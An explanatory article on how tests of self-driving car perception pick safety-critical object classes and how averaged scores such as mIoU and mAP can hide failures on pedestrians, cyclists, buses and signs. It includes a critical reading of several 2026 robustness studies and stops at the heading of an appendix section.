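# Safety-critical object classes in tests of self-driving perception

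## Why some object classes are called safety-critical, and how averages can hide them

A self-driving car's perception system uses sensor data to work out where objects are and sort each into an object class, such as car, bus, pedestrian, cyclist or traffic sign. The sensors are cameras and, in many cars, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Deep neural networks do most of the locating and sorting. They learn from large collections of images in which people have marked the objects by hand. Testers keep other marked images out of the training and use them to measure how often the network is right.

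Some perception errors are far more dangerous than others. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, note that mistaking a tree for a lamppost is irrelevant to safety, but mistaking a pedestrian for part of the street can be fatal. Testers therefore label certain classes, usually pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs, as safety-critical, meaning that missing one is likely to cause serious harm. They check whether the system still finds these classes in darkness, in rain, through a blurred lens or behind an obstacle. Whether a test can expose a dangerous weakness depends heavily on which classes testers choose, and also on how they combine thousands of hits and misses into one score.

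### What the scores measure

Testers usually give the system one of two tasks. In object detection, the system draws a box around each object and names its class. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel and draws no boxes, so five people standing close together may appear as a single patch of pedestrian pixels.

Both tasks need a rule for how close a prediction has to come to the truth. The common one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that they cover together. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, write it for a detected box D and a true box G as

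IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

If both boxes have an area of 2 and overlap by 1, they cover a total area of 3, so the IoU is 0.33. In detection, a prediction matches a real object only if their IoU meets a threshold. Volk and colleagues cite thresholds of 0.5 for Pascal VOC and 0.7 for KITTI, two well-known benchmarks (public test sets with fixed scoring rules), and add that the threshold can vary with the class. A real object with no matching prediction is a miss, or false negative, and a prediction with no matching real object is a false alarm.

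A fixed IoU threshold penalizes the same pixel error more heavily on narrow objects. Suppose a detector places every box 5 pixels too far to the left. A car 100 pixels wide gets an IoU of 95/105, or 0.90. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide gets 15/25, or 0.60, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but counts as a miss at 0.7.

For segmentation, testers compute the IoU for each class over the whole test set and take the plain average, the mean IoU (mIoU). If the IoU is 0.98 for road, 0.94 for car and 0.78 for pedestrian, the mIoU is 0.90. Averaging over classes gives pedestrians the same weight as road, which the share of correctly labeled pixels does not. A pedestrian who fills 2,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image makes up 0.2% of it, so a network could label that person as road, get everything else right and still be correct on 99.8% of pixels.

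Within a class, though, large regions still dominate the score. One pedestrian close to the camera might cover 20,000 pixels, while three farther away cover 500 each. A network that outlines the near pedestrian perfectly but misses the other three has a pedestrian IoU of 20,000/21,500, or 0.93, despite overlooking three of the four people. Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that pixel coverage is the wrong basis for judging safety and count overlooked people instead.

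Average precision (AP) is the usual score for detection. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and the user chooses a cut-off below which boxes are discarded. A stricter cut-off brings fewer false alarms but more misses. AP summarises performance on one class across all cut-offs. Testers rank the boxes by confidence and go down the list, and at each correct box they note the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. They then average these values over all the real objects, entering zero for any object the detector never found. If a scene has four pedestrians and the detector produces four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed pedestrian counts as zero, so AP is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the calculation in slightly different ways. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over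 all classes. If cars score 0.90, pedestrians 0.69 and cyclists 0.60, mAP is 0.73.

A robustness test measures how far such scores fall when conditions are worse than those in ordinary test data. Testers can collect images in real rain or darkness, or they can apply corruptions, which are controlled degradations such as added blur. If a detector finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in clear images and 80 of the same 100 after testers darken the images, its score has fallen by 15 percentage points. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, call the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that a change in light, weather or sensor noise can greatly alter a network's output even though the scene is the same. Darkness is a realistic condition to test, since 76% of pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2024 happened in the dark, according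 to *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Why pedestrians, cyclists and signs

Safety engineers commonly define risk as exposure (how often something happens) multiplied by severity (how bad the result is). Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch, a car-parts supplier, point out that ordinary machine learning accounts only for exposure. Each training example counts equally, and the standard measure of error ignores that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can account for severity by giving dangerous errors more weight or by showing the network more examples of dangerous cases. Labeling a class safety-critical is a rather crude way to account for severity in a test.

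Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are severe mainly because these road users lack protection. Volk and colleagues therefore divide road users into vulnerable road users and people inside a vehicle with a crumple zone, such as a car, van, truck or tram. Higher speeds increase the difference in severity. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a pedestrian's risk of death rises 4.5 times when the speed of the car that hits them goes from 50 to 65 km/h. A pedestrian can therefore die even when the system detects them, if the detection comes too late for full braking.

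People are also harder to recognise than cars. They cover fewer pixels at the same distance and vary more in outline. Abrecht and colleagues mention wheelchair users, who are much rarer than people on foot both on the street and in the data. They also cite an analysis of synthetic images in which a pedestrian's attributes strongly affected whether a detector found the pedestrian.

A perception system also passes its classes to software that forecasts where each object will move next, so a wrong class can lead to a wrong forecast even when the box is in the right place. Argo AI, a self-driving developer that closed in 2022, made this a central argument in six technical guidelines it wrote with the League of American Bicyclists, a national advocacy group. The first guideline is that cyclists should be a distinct object class because they behave differently from both pedestrians and scooter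 users. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that Argo AI and the League wanted developers to label a diverse set of bicycle images, including recumbents, unicycles, electric bikes and bicycles with trailers. They also wanted forecasting models specific to cyclists, who may ride between lanes of cars, yield at a stop sign instead of stopping, get off and walk, or swerve around a car door that suddenly opens.

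The guidelines are voluntary and came with no measurements, so they do not establish how much a separate class improves detection or forecasting. Their reasoning is still useful to a tester because it bases the class list (the classes that a dataset labels or a test scores) on what the car has to do next. If cyclists and pedestrians required the same forecast and manoeuvre, there would be little reason to separate them.

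Traffic signs are on the list for a different reason. Missing a stop sign is dangerous because the car may break the rule the sign conveys, not because it may hit the sign, as it might a pedestrian. The shape of the road often does not reveal that rule, since two streets may cross at the same angle and have the same width whether or not one of them has to give way. Abrecht and colleagues use the stop sign as their running example, because a car whose network misses it may drive straight into the junction. The harm depends on the particular error, though. They note that if the network mistakes a sign it has never seen for a different one, and both require a stop, the car still behaves correctly.

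These reasons don't make every member of a class equally important. An undetected pedestrian far from the car's path poses less danger than an undetected truck straight ahead, so some researchers weight each object by its distance, speed and direction. A class list is simpler to apply and easier to compare across tests, which probably explains much of its appeal.

### Who dies on the road, and who counts as vulnerable

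Crash statistics provide an independent check on the three classes usually called safety-critical. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed to save lives* (2026) puts road deaths worldwide in 2025 at 1.16 million. More than half of those killed were outside a car, and nearly a third were motorcyclists.

The most recent global figures with a fuller split by type of road user are for 2021. They appear in *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*, a release from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Two sources give newer regional shares: the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* and *Fatality Facts 2024*, the yearly summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

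| Deaths in | Source | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Motorcyclists | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | PAHO | 30% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
| European Union, 2024 | European Commission | 44% | 18% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 2024 | IIHS | 58% | 18% | 16% | 3% |

The categories do not match exactly. For example, the global figure for motorcyclists includes riders of powered three-wheelers, and the European one includes mopeds. Estimates also differ. Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths but US records lone vote* cites figures from The Lancet that put pedestrians at almost a third of road deaths. Even so, motorcyclists' share is at least twice that of cyclists in each row, and in the European Union it is also larger than that of pedestrians. In the United States, 6,228 motorcyclists and 1,103 cyclists died in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*.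 NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) reports that the death rate per mile travelled was almost 27 times as high for motorcyclists as for car occupants.

Judged by exposure and severity, motorcyclists have a stronger claim to be a safety-critical class than cyclists do, but they are easily left out. For example, Brüggemann and colleagues used images from KI-Absicherung, a German project on the safety of AI in driving. The project chose to study pedestrians partly because they were the largest group of people killed who were not motor vehicle occupants. In the European figures, pedestrians are the largest such group only if motorcyclists count as occupants.

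A group's share of road deaths is an imperfect guide to what a perception test should cover. Some motorcyclists die in crashes that involve no other vehicle, so better perception in another car would not have saved them. The shares also vary by place. The European Commission reports that vulnerable road users account for 70% of road deaths in European towns and cities, so tests for an urban taxi service and a motorway truck could reasonably start from different lists of safety-critical classes.

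Legal definitions also differ on who belongs to the group. The European Union's vehicle safety regulation defines vulnerable road users as "non-motorised road users", in particular cyclists and pedestrians, together with users of powered two-wheelers, which includes motorcyclists. The US highway statute (title 23 of the US Code, section 148) defines a vulnerable road user as a "nonmotorist", which excludes motorcyclists. However, NHTSA's *Comparing Demographic Trends in Vulnerable Road User Fatalities and the U.S. Population* includes them. On the IIHS shares for 2024, pedestrians and cyclists make up 21% of US road deaths, and adding motorcyclists raises the figure to 37%. Readers therefore can't learn much from a developer's good results for "vulnerable road users" unless they know which definition applies.

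Class definitions also change over time. Since 2022, NHTSA has counted people on motorised bicycles as cyclists instead of motorcyclists, and in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* it warns readers to consider this when comparing years. A dataset that changes its definition of "cyclist" creates the same problem for comparing detectors.

### Three ways a class can disappear from a score

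Even when everyone agrees that a kind of road user matters, the final score may not reflect how well the system perceives them. Their class can be left out of the score, merged with another class, or averaged with so many others that it has little effect.

The simplest way an average can hide a class is by leaving it out. If a test doesn't score a class, the detector can miss every member of it without changing the result. Volk and colleagues note that the standard metrics cover only annotated objects. Electric scooters arrived after many detection datasets were complete, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on such data to generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. The network has few alternatives, because the usual classifier divides its confidence among a fixed set of classes. The system may then detect a rider but predict their motion as if they were walking, although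 they are moving at several times walking speed, and a test without a scooter class would not reveal the problem.

Benchmark organisers may also leave a carefully labelled class out of the official score, often because it has too few examples. A tester can still compute the missing figure from the labels.

Merging puts several narrow classes into one broad superclass. The nuScenes benchmark, for example, scores adults, children and police officers together as pedestrians. Suppose that 98% of the pedestrians in a test are adults, whom the system detects 95% of the time, and 2% are children, whom it detects 40% of the time. The merged detection rate is

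0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%

The merged rate is barely a point below the rate for adults, yet in a test with 10,000 pedestrians the system missed 120 of the 200 children. The merged rate can even rise when detection of children gets worse. If a new version of the software detects 96% of adults and no children at all, the merged rate rises to 94.1%, and anyone who looks only at that number will record an improvement.

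There are still good reasons to merge children and adults into one class. Mistaking a child for an adult does no harm if the car brakes for both, and a detector can learn the general look of a person from all the examples together. The problem is reporting only the merged score. Abrecht and colleagues recommend evaluating slices, or chosen subgroups of the test data, separately. A tester can do this without changing the detector's classes, as long as the labels record who is a child.

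Dilution can hide a failure in a class that has its own score. In a segmentation test with 19 equally weighted classes, the number in the Cityscapes street-scene benchmark, the mean falls by only 78/19, or 4.1 points, if the IoU of one class drops from 78 to 0. A mean of 80 would fall to 75.9 whether the system had stopped recognizing cyclists, for example, or had lost 4.1 points in every class because the edges of its regions had become a little less exact. If the other 18 classes each gained 4.3 points while one failed, the mean would not change.

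Dilution grows with the number of classes. The same fall of 78 points in one class lowers a mean over three classes by 26 points and a mean over a hundred by 0.78. A longer, finer list is the natural way to fix omission and merging, but it makes each class count for less in the average. A tester can address this by publishing the score for every class beside the mean, or by requiring a minimum score for each safety-critical class so that gains on buildings or sky cannot make up for a loss on pedestrians.

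### Why rare classes are hard to measure

Another problem with reporting each class separately is that some classes have very few examples. Driving data have a long tail, meaning that a few classes, such as cars, appear constantly while many others appear only occasionally. Abrecht and colleagues expect detectors to do worse on classes, or variants of a class, that rarely appear in the data. The scores for these classes are also the least certain.

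Suppose a test set contains 30 wheelchair users and the system misses 3. The observed miss rate is 10%, but another 30 wheelchair users might have produced 1 miss or 6. A 95% confidence interval is the standard way to express this uncertainty. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. For 3 misses in 30, the exact binomial interval runs from about 2% to 27%, so the system may detect wheelchair users nearly as well as everyone else, or it may miss more than a quarter of them. With 300 misses in 3,000 examples, the observed rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to between 8.9% and 11.1%. If the system misses none of the 30, the interval still extends to almost 12%.

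Small samples are a bigger problem for robustness tests than for ordinary ones, because robustness tests compare two uncertain numbers. Suppose a system misses 3 of 30 wheelchair users in daylight and 6 of another 30 at night. The miss rate has doubled, but if lighting made no difference, nine misses spread at random over the two groups would produce a gap at least this wide nearly half the time. Splitting the data further by rain, occlusion or distance soon leaves only ten examples in each group, and with one miss in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. A tester who corrupts the same 30 images instead of collecting a second set avoids chance differences between two groups of people, but still has only 30 people.

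These intervals are also accurate only if the examples are independent. Driving data come largely from video, where the same person may appear in dozens of nearly identical frames. Thirty images of one wheelchair user crossing one street hold much less information than images of thirty different people, so the calculated intervals are too narrow.

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many examples, and collecting them on ordinary trips requires a lot of driving when the class appears once in thousands of kilometres. Testers can instead look for rare road users, stage scenes with them or generate synthetic images, and Abrecht and colleagues accept test sets that deliberately depart from the real mix of traffic for this purpose. Wheelchair users may make up a tenth of the people in such a set, so its average no longer estimates how the car would do on an ordinary day.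 The miss rate for wheelchair users becomes much more precise, provided that the people and scenes in the test resemble those the car will meet.

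## An experiment with blurred, darkened and blocked street images

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) tested whether an average score hides failures on safety-critical classes. They degraded street photographs from the Cityscapes benchmark and gave them to three segmentation models and three vision-language models, which connect images with text. They conclude that performance falls faster on safety-critical classes, such as pedestrians and traffic signs, than on other classes, and that the average score, mIoU, hides this. Their results support this for traffic signs and riders but not for pedestrians. Scores for buses and trucks fall almost to zero, which Cheng and Li do not discuss.

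### Nine degraded versions of each image

Cityscapes contains street scenes from 50 cities, with fine labels for 5,000 images. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, all of them show daytime in good or medium weather, so Cheng and Li had to simulate bad conditions. They applied darkness, motion blur and occlusion separately, each at three severities, producing nine degraded versions of every clean image.

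The experimenters darkened images with gamma correction and added random noise. Gamma correction raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ. At the heaviest setting, γ = 3, a brightness of 0.9 becomes 0.73, but 0.5 becomes 0.125 and 0.2 becomes 0.008. A bright sky therefore stays visible while a person in shadow turns almost black. Real night scenes also contain headlights, street lamps and glare, which this method does not add.

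The researchers simulated motion blur by averaging each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line, which was 25 pixels long at the heaviest setting. That setting would smear a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide across 34 pixels. They simulated occlusion by masking a randomly placed rectangle covering about 8%, 15% or 25% of the image. The 8% rectangle misses any particular distant pedestrian in roughly eleven images out of twelve, so it is a weak test of whether a system copes with hidden people.

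### Which classes lost the most

Cheng and Li publish scores for each class only for DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, and they number the columns from c1 to c19 without naming the classes. They presumably kept the benchmark's standard order, from road to bicycle, which Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016) use in the tables of *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. On clean images, the five highest scores are in the columns where that order puts road, building, vegetation, sky and car, which are also the five best classes for the DeepLabv3+ entry on the official Cityscapes results page. This match supports the mapping, but the mapping is still an inference, and the check could not detect a swap between two classes with similar scores.

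The table gives the inferred IoU, in percent, for the road and ten kinds of object.

| Class | Clean | Heaviest darkness | Heaviest blur | Heaviest occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78 | 38 | 46 | 50 |
| Rider | 51 | 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Bicycle | 79 | 18 | 49 | 44 |
| Motorcycle | 67 | 5 | 11 | 37 |
| Traffic sign | 74 | 14 | 33 | 53 |
| Traffic light | 69 | 26 | 15 | 50 |
| Car | 93 | 41 | 76 | 56 |
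| Truck | 79 | 3 | 57 | 8 |
| Bus | 88 | 0 | 47 | 31 |
| Train | 81 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Road | 98 | 82 | 84 | 76 |
| mIoU, all 19 classes | 77 | 26 | 43 | 41 |

Cheng and Li write that pedestrians, bicycles and traffic signs show "disproportionately rapid degradation". One way to test this is to compare how much of its clean score each class keeps with how much the mean keeps. In the heaviest darkness, the mean keeps about a third, signs 19%, bicycles 23% and riders 2%. Pedestrians keep 49%, and only road, sky and building clearly keep more. In the heaviest blur, the mean keeps 56%, signs 45%, riders 8% and pedestrians 59%. Pedestrians keep at least as large a share as the mean in all nine degraded settings, although in some the gap is within rounding error.

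The occlusion results support the claim even less. At the heaviest setting, signs keep 72% of their score, compared with 53% for the mean, and riders do about as well as the mean. Only truck and train come close to zero under severe occlusion, although Cheng and Li write that several critical classes do.

Pedestrians are a bad example of a class whose failure the average conceals, but these results don't show that pedestrians are safe. An IoU of 38 is poor, and it may still hide the loss of many small, distant people.

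Buses are a much better example. The IoU for buses falls from 88 on clean images to 81 in mild darkness, 18 at the middle setting and 0 at the heaviest. Cheng and Li liken the middle setting, where the IoU for pedestrians is still 60, to a city at night with artificial lighting. Failing to detect a bus straight ahead clearly endangers the car's occupants, but a tester who looked only at pedestrians, cyclists and signs would have missed this drop.

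### Reading a score near zero

A low IoU can mean that the network misses real trucks or that it labels other things as trucks. The truck score under occlusion looks suspicious for this reason. It drops from 79 to 17 at the mildest setting, when the rectangle hides only 8% of the image, which is far too little to hide most trucks. DeepLabV3+ may be labelling part of the rectangle itself as a truck. Suppose trucks fill 0.3% of all pixels and the network still finds nine-tenths of that area, but also labels a fifth of each rectangle, or 1.6% of all pixels, as truck. The IoU is then

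0.27 / (0.3 + 1.6) = 14%

even though the network has overlooked hardly any trucks. Cheng and Li do not report false alarms for each class, so the published scores can't settle which explanation is right. The bus score of 0 in darkness is less ambiguous, because the network can have labelled almost none of the real bus area correctly.

An IoU of 0 does not show which wrong class the network assigned. This matters because a car that would brake for a bus labelled as a truck may not brake for one labelled as road. Testers can distinguish these cases with a confusion matrix, a table of how the network labelled the pixels of each true class, but Cheng and Li do not include one.

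An older experiment suggests why recognition of buses might decline before recognition of people. In *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, Kamann and Rother (2020) painted every pixel of one Cityscapes class with that class's average colour, which removed the surface texture but left the outline. A standard DeepLabv3+ network still labelled 73% of person pixels and 63% of rider pixels correctly, but only 16% of bus pixels and 14% of truck pixels. The network seems to recognise people mainly by shape and large vehicles mainly by surface detail, which darkness and noise destroy. Kamann and Rother also note that trucks and trains are rarer than cars in the training images.

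They also measured these classes under simulated weather, and this time labelled the columns. In snow, pedestrians scored 26, almost exactly the mean, while buses scored 12, trucks 8 and riders 6. The order was much the same in frost, and traffic signs scored well above the mean in both conditions. Texture does not easily explain the low scores for riders, since the network recognised most of them from their outlines alone. Their rarity or their resemblance to pedestrians may matter more.

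Tests on real night images partly support the experiment's results. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) covers methods that brighten dark photographs before a network segments them. With four of these methods, pedestrians scored between 30 and 46, and riders between 0 and 15. The results table omits trucks and buses, but the stated means match the listed scores only if both classes count as zero. For one method, the stated mean is 47.7, but the mean of the 17 listed classes alone would be 53.3. The zeros could mean that the network found no trucks or buses, or that the test images contained none. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct evidence for signs. Detection collapsed in all three models that were trained on daytime images and tested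 on real night images.

It is uncertain how far the pattern extends to other segmentation networks. In the heaviest darkness, Mask2Former's mIoU fell only from 64 to 49, so it may still have recognized buses. The third network, SegFormer, has exactly the same mIoU as DeepLabV3+ in five of the nine degraded settings, including all three levels of occlusion. Two networks could match that often by chance, but a copying error seems at least as likely, so it would be unwise to treat SegFormer's results as independent confirmation.

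### A rate that depends on the length of the list

Cheng and Li gave the same images to CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL. CLIP and SigLIP score how well an image matches a phrase, and the experiment takes the K class names with the highest scores. Qwen2-VL writes text, which Cheng and Li search for class names. None of the three receives the output of a segmentation network, so the experiment compares how the same degraded image affects separate systems. It does not show errors passing from one system to the next.

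The main measure for the safety-critical classes is the critical omission rate (COR), the share of images in which the model fails to mention at least one critical class that is present:

COR = (1/N) Σ I(C_crit(xᵢ) ⊈ C_vlm(x̃ᵢ))

Here N is the number of images, C_crit(xᵢ) is the set of critical classes present in image i, and C_vlm(x̃ᵢ) is the set of classes in the model's answer for the degraded version. The indicator I is 1 if at least one of the image's critical classes is missing from that answer and 0 otherwise.

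The result therefore depends on which classes are critical, and Cheng and Li are inconsistent about which ones are. In the introduction they name pedestrians and traffic signs. They add cyclists when they define the rate, replace cyclists with traffic lights in the caption of the per-class table, and name bicycles in the results. In an illustrated example they check eight classes, including cars, trucks and buses. Most of these lists are given as examples, and they never give a definitive list.

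Testers must also decide what counts as a "cyclist", because Cityscapes has no such class. Cordts and colleagues label the person as a rider and the bicycle separately. Riders also include people on motorcycles, horses and scooters, and people in wheelchairs. Someone pushing a bicycle is labeled as a person. If a tester uses the bicycle class to stand for cyclists, a description that leaves out a row of parked bicycles counts as a critical omission. If the tester uses the rider class, leaving out a motorcyclist can count as one.

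The length of the list matters as much as its contents. If an image contains n critical classes and the model mentions each independently with probability p, the chance of at least one omission is

1 − pⁿ

If a model has the same 0.8 probability (p) of mentioning each class, and omissions are independent, the share of images with at least one omission is 20% for one class, 49% for three, 67% for five and 83% for eight. Real omissions aren't independent. Even so, adding a class to the list can never lower the rate, because every image that already had an omission still has one.

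On clean images, the omission rate is 0.94 for CLIP, 0.92 for SigLIP and 0.72 for Qwen2-VL. Under the simple model above, CLIP's 0.94 would mean that it mentions each class 39% of the time if every image contains three critical classes, or 70% of the time if every image contains eight, so we can't tell from the rate alone how often CLIP mentions each class. Cheng and Li do not publish omission rates for each class, so we also can't tell whether the models left out pedestrians or signs.

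### Why bad images sometimes gave better rates

A rate of 0.94 on clean images also can hardly get any worse. If CLIP lists a pedestrian and a cyclist in a clear photograph but leaves out a traffic sign, the image counts as an omission. If it lists none of the three after the image is darkened, the image still counts as one omission, although CLIP now misses both road users as well. CLIP's rate stays at 0.94 at all three levels of darkness, which could mean that darkness made no difference, or that it made a large difference in images already counted as omissions. Measuring the share of critical classes omitted would distinguish the two, since in this example it rises from one-third to all.

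SigLIP's rate is no higher in any degraded setting than on clean images, and it falls to 0.78 under the heaviest occlusion. CLIP's rate falls from 0.94 to 0.80 under the mildest occlusion. Hiding part of a street should not make a model better at listing what is there, so the drops probably come from how the test builds the list.

Taking only the top K classes can force the model to omit some. If K is 3 and an image contains a pedestrian, a cyclist, a sign and a traffic light, the model must leave one out even if it recognises all four. It must leave out another for each place taken by a less important class, such as car or building. Cheng and Li do not state K or say which class names compete for the places, so some of the omissions may have been unavoidable.

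The fixed length of the ranked list could also explain the improvement under occlusion. When the rectangle changes the ranking, a class that isn't in the scene may drop off the list and make room for one that is. Omissions and hallucinations (mentions of absent classes) would then fall together, as they do for CLIP and SigLIP at every level of occlusion. Qwen2-VL has no fixed list length, and its omissions rise under occlusion even though its hallucinations fall. This difference fits the explanation but does not prove it. Alternatively, the scoring may have excluded objects behind the rectangle, although the published formula uses the classes in the original image.

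Some of these changes may also be due to chance, because Cheng and Li probably tested the vision-language models on only 50 images. They do not state the number, but all 30 published omission rates are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. With a much larger sample, about half of the rates should have ended in an odd digit. One of the 30 error rates for a separate safety question, 0.89, is not a multiple of 0.02, so the number is not certain. Cityscapes provides 500 validation images.

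If the sample was 50 images, CLIP listed every critical class in 3 of the clean ones, and the drop from 0.94 to 0.80 reflects a net change of 7 images. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen2-VL's clean rate of 0.72 would be about 0.58 to 0.84. Although every setting used the same images, a few unusual scenes could account for many of the differences.

Cheng and Li report a moderate negative correlation between the omission rate and mIoU, meaning that omissions become more common as segmentation gets worse. The ten conditions in their tables do not show this negative correlation when DeepLabV3+'s mIoU is used. The correlation is close to zero for CLIP and Qwen2-VL, and about +0.7 for SigLIP, whose omissions became rarer as segmentation got worse. The finding that mIoU is a poor guide to the omission rate still holds, but the omission rate is so close to its ceiling that it would correlate poorly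 with almost any measure.

The safety question has a similar problem. Cheng and Li asked whether it was safe to proceed and counted any unclear answer as wrong. Qwen2-VL gave a usable yes or no for only 4% of clean images, so its error rate was 1.00 before any degradation. That rate reflects how the model phrases its answers more than whether it detected a pedestrian.

### A larger test with hazard prompts

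*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, June 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by giving each image a single label, hazardous or not. Richards tested CLIP on 2,000 images from BDD100K, another driving dataset, with seven kinds of corruption at five severities. CLIP compared each image with six hazardous descriptions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is the image's highest similarity to a hazardous description minus its highest similarity to a harmless one. An image with a positive score is labelled hazardous, and Richards measured how often corruption changed the label.

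Motion blur changed 24.2% of verdicts, the most of any corruption, and in most of those cases CLIP stopped reporting a hazard. Low light changed 15.4%, again mostly because CLIP stopped reporting hazards. Occlusion changed 17.8%, but CLIP began to report a hazard in 15.3% of images and stopped in only 2.5%. A combined rate would treat these errors alike, although a false hazard could make a car brake for nothing and a missed one could let it keep driving towards a person.

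These rates measure stability, not accuracy. Richards compares CLIP's output for each altered image with its output for the clean image, so a hazard that CLIP missed in both counts as stable. A hazard that disappears in the altered image may have been a false alarm in the clean one.

The score also depends on the choice of classes. The hazardous descriptions cover pedestrians, cyclists, stopped vehicles, debris, construction zones and emergency vehicles, but not traffic signs or lights, so CLIP could fail to recognize every stop sign without directly affecting the score. Because only the best match counts, a change from one hazard to another doesn't affect the verdict. For example, if CLIP matched a blurred pedestrian to road debris, the test would still record a stable hazard. Under motion blur, the best-matching hazardous description changed in 69% of images.

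Adding a description to the hazardous list can only raise the score, so a longer list makes CLIP report more hazards, real and false. For the critical omission rate, a longer list can only produce more failures. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

### Tests of newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, SigLIP from 2023 and Qwen2-VL from 2024, so their results are limited evidence about the best models of late 2026. Cheng and Li also show one street scene to a more capable, proprietary GPT model and describe its behaviour as similar. In the published example, however, the model's output lists the pedestrians, bicycles, traffic light and traffic sign for all ten versions of the image. Only its advice changes, from "no" to "uncertain", when the largest rectangle blocks the centre of the view. That seems a reasonable answer when the road is hidden, and one scene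 is not enough to establish a failure rate.

A model can also name the right classes by guessing from what driving scenes usually contain. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes DriveBench, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, where vision-language models relied heavily on such language priors when images degraded. A model that lists pedestrians and signs for every city street would have a low omission rate even on a black image. Testers can catch this by including streets without pedestrians and reporting false alarms for each class alongside omissions. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) also tests driving models under corruptions and sensor failures, with an emphasis on whether their answers are based on the image.

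Some newer systems, called vision-language-action models, plan a car's path from camera images without having to name any object, so testers can score the path directly. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) includes a scene in which one model's planning score falls from 94 on the clean image to 86 at a blur radius of 5. At a radius of 6, the planned path leaves the drivable area. The scene was selected to contrast this model with a more robust one, so it does not show how common such sudden failures are.

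When a test scores the path, the tester doesn't have to decide which classes a model should mention, but still has to decide which objects to obscure. Cheng and Li placed their rectangles at random, so many of them must have covered only buildings or empty road. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) instead controls where the corruption falls relative to the hazard. A tester can therefore check what happens when an important object is hard to see in the image, provided the tester has counted that object as a hazard.

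## Robustness benchmarks that report cars first

Cheng and Li degraded only camera images. Other researchers have run larger tests of 3D object detection, in which a system draws a three-dimensional box around each object, usually from lidar data and sometimes from camera images too. Some of these tests report scores for individual classes, and they show that the effect of a corruption can depend almost entirely on the class. In one benchmark, four lidar detectors lost about 33 points of average precision (AP) on cars in simulated rain and almost nothing on pedestrians. In simulated fog, the same detectors lost 9 points on cars and nearly their whole score on pedestrians. Researchers usually quote the car results from this benchmark.

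### How KITTI-C and nuScenes-C work

For *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 corruptions and applied them to three public driving datasets, creating KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. The method comes from tests on photographs, such as *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which used 15 corruptions. The 27 corruptions imitate bad weather, sensor faults, motion, unusual or partly hidden objects, and poor alignment between camera and lidar. Each has five severities. For example, one deletes between 6% and 30% of the lidar points at random, and another shifts every point by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 cm.

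nuScenes-C uses all 27 corruptions but KITTI-C only 24. KITTI lacks the timing and location data that two of the others need, and it labels only objects in front of the car, so narrowing the lidar's field of view would make little sense.

The loss from a corruption is a detector's AP on the original (clean) data minus its AP on the corrupted data. Dong and colleagues average the corrupted AP over all corruptions and severities to get one figure for each detector. For cars, the lidar detector PV-RCNN scores 84.4 on clean data and 72.6 on corrupted data, a loss of 11.8 points. They also divide the loss by the clean score, which gives 14% here. The two measures of loss can rank classes differently, because 10 points is a much larger share of a score of 50 than of a score of 80.

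KITTI labels eight classes: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. It has no class for motorcyclists. The standard evaluation scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Dong and colleagues' main KITTI-C table covers only cars at moderate difficulty, the middle of three levels based on an object's size and visibility.

Later papers have kept this convention. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report their KITTI-C results as AP for cars at moderate difficulty. Their best model's score falls from 88.1 on clean data to 85.5 in simulated snow. But they trained its image component on the benchmark's own types of corruption, so the small drop does not show how the model would handle types that were not in its training data.

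nuScenes-C instead reports a mean over ten classes. *DepthFusion* (2025), for instance, gives an average loss of 6.68 points of mAP for its lighter model. That figure does not show which classes lost the most.

### The pedestrian and cyclist scores in the appendix

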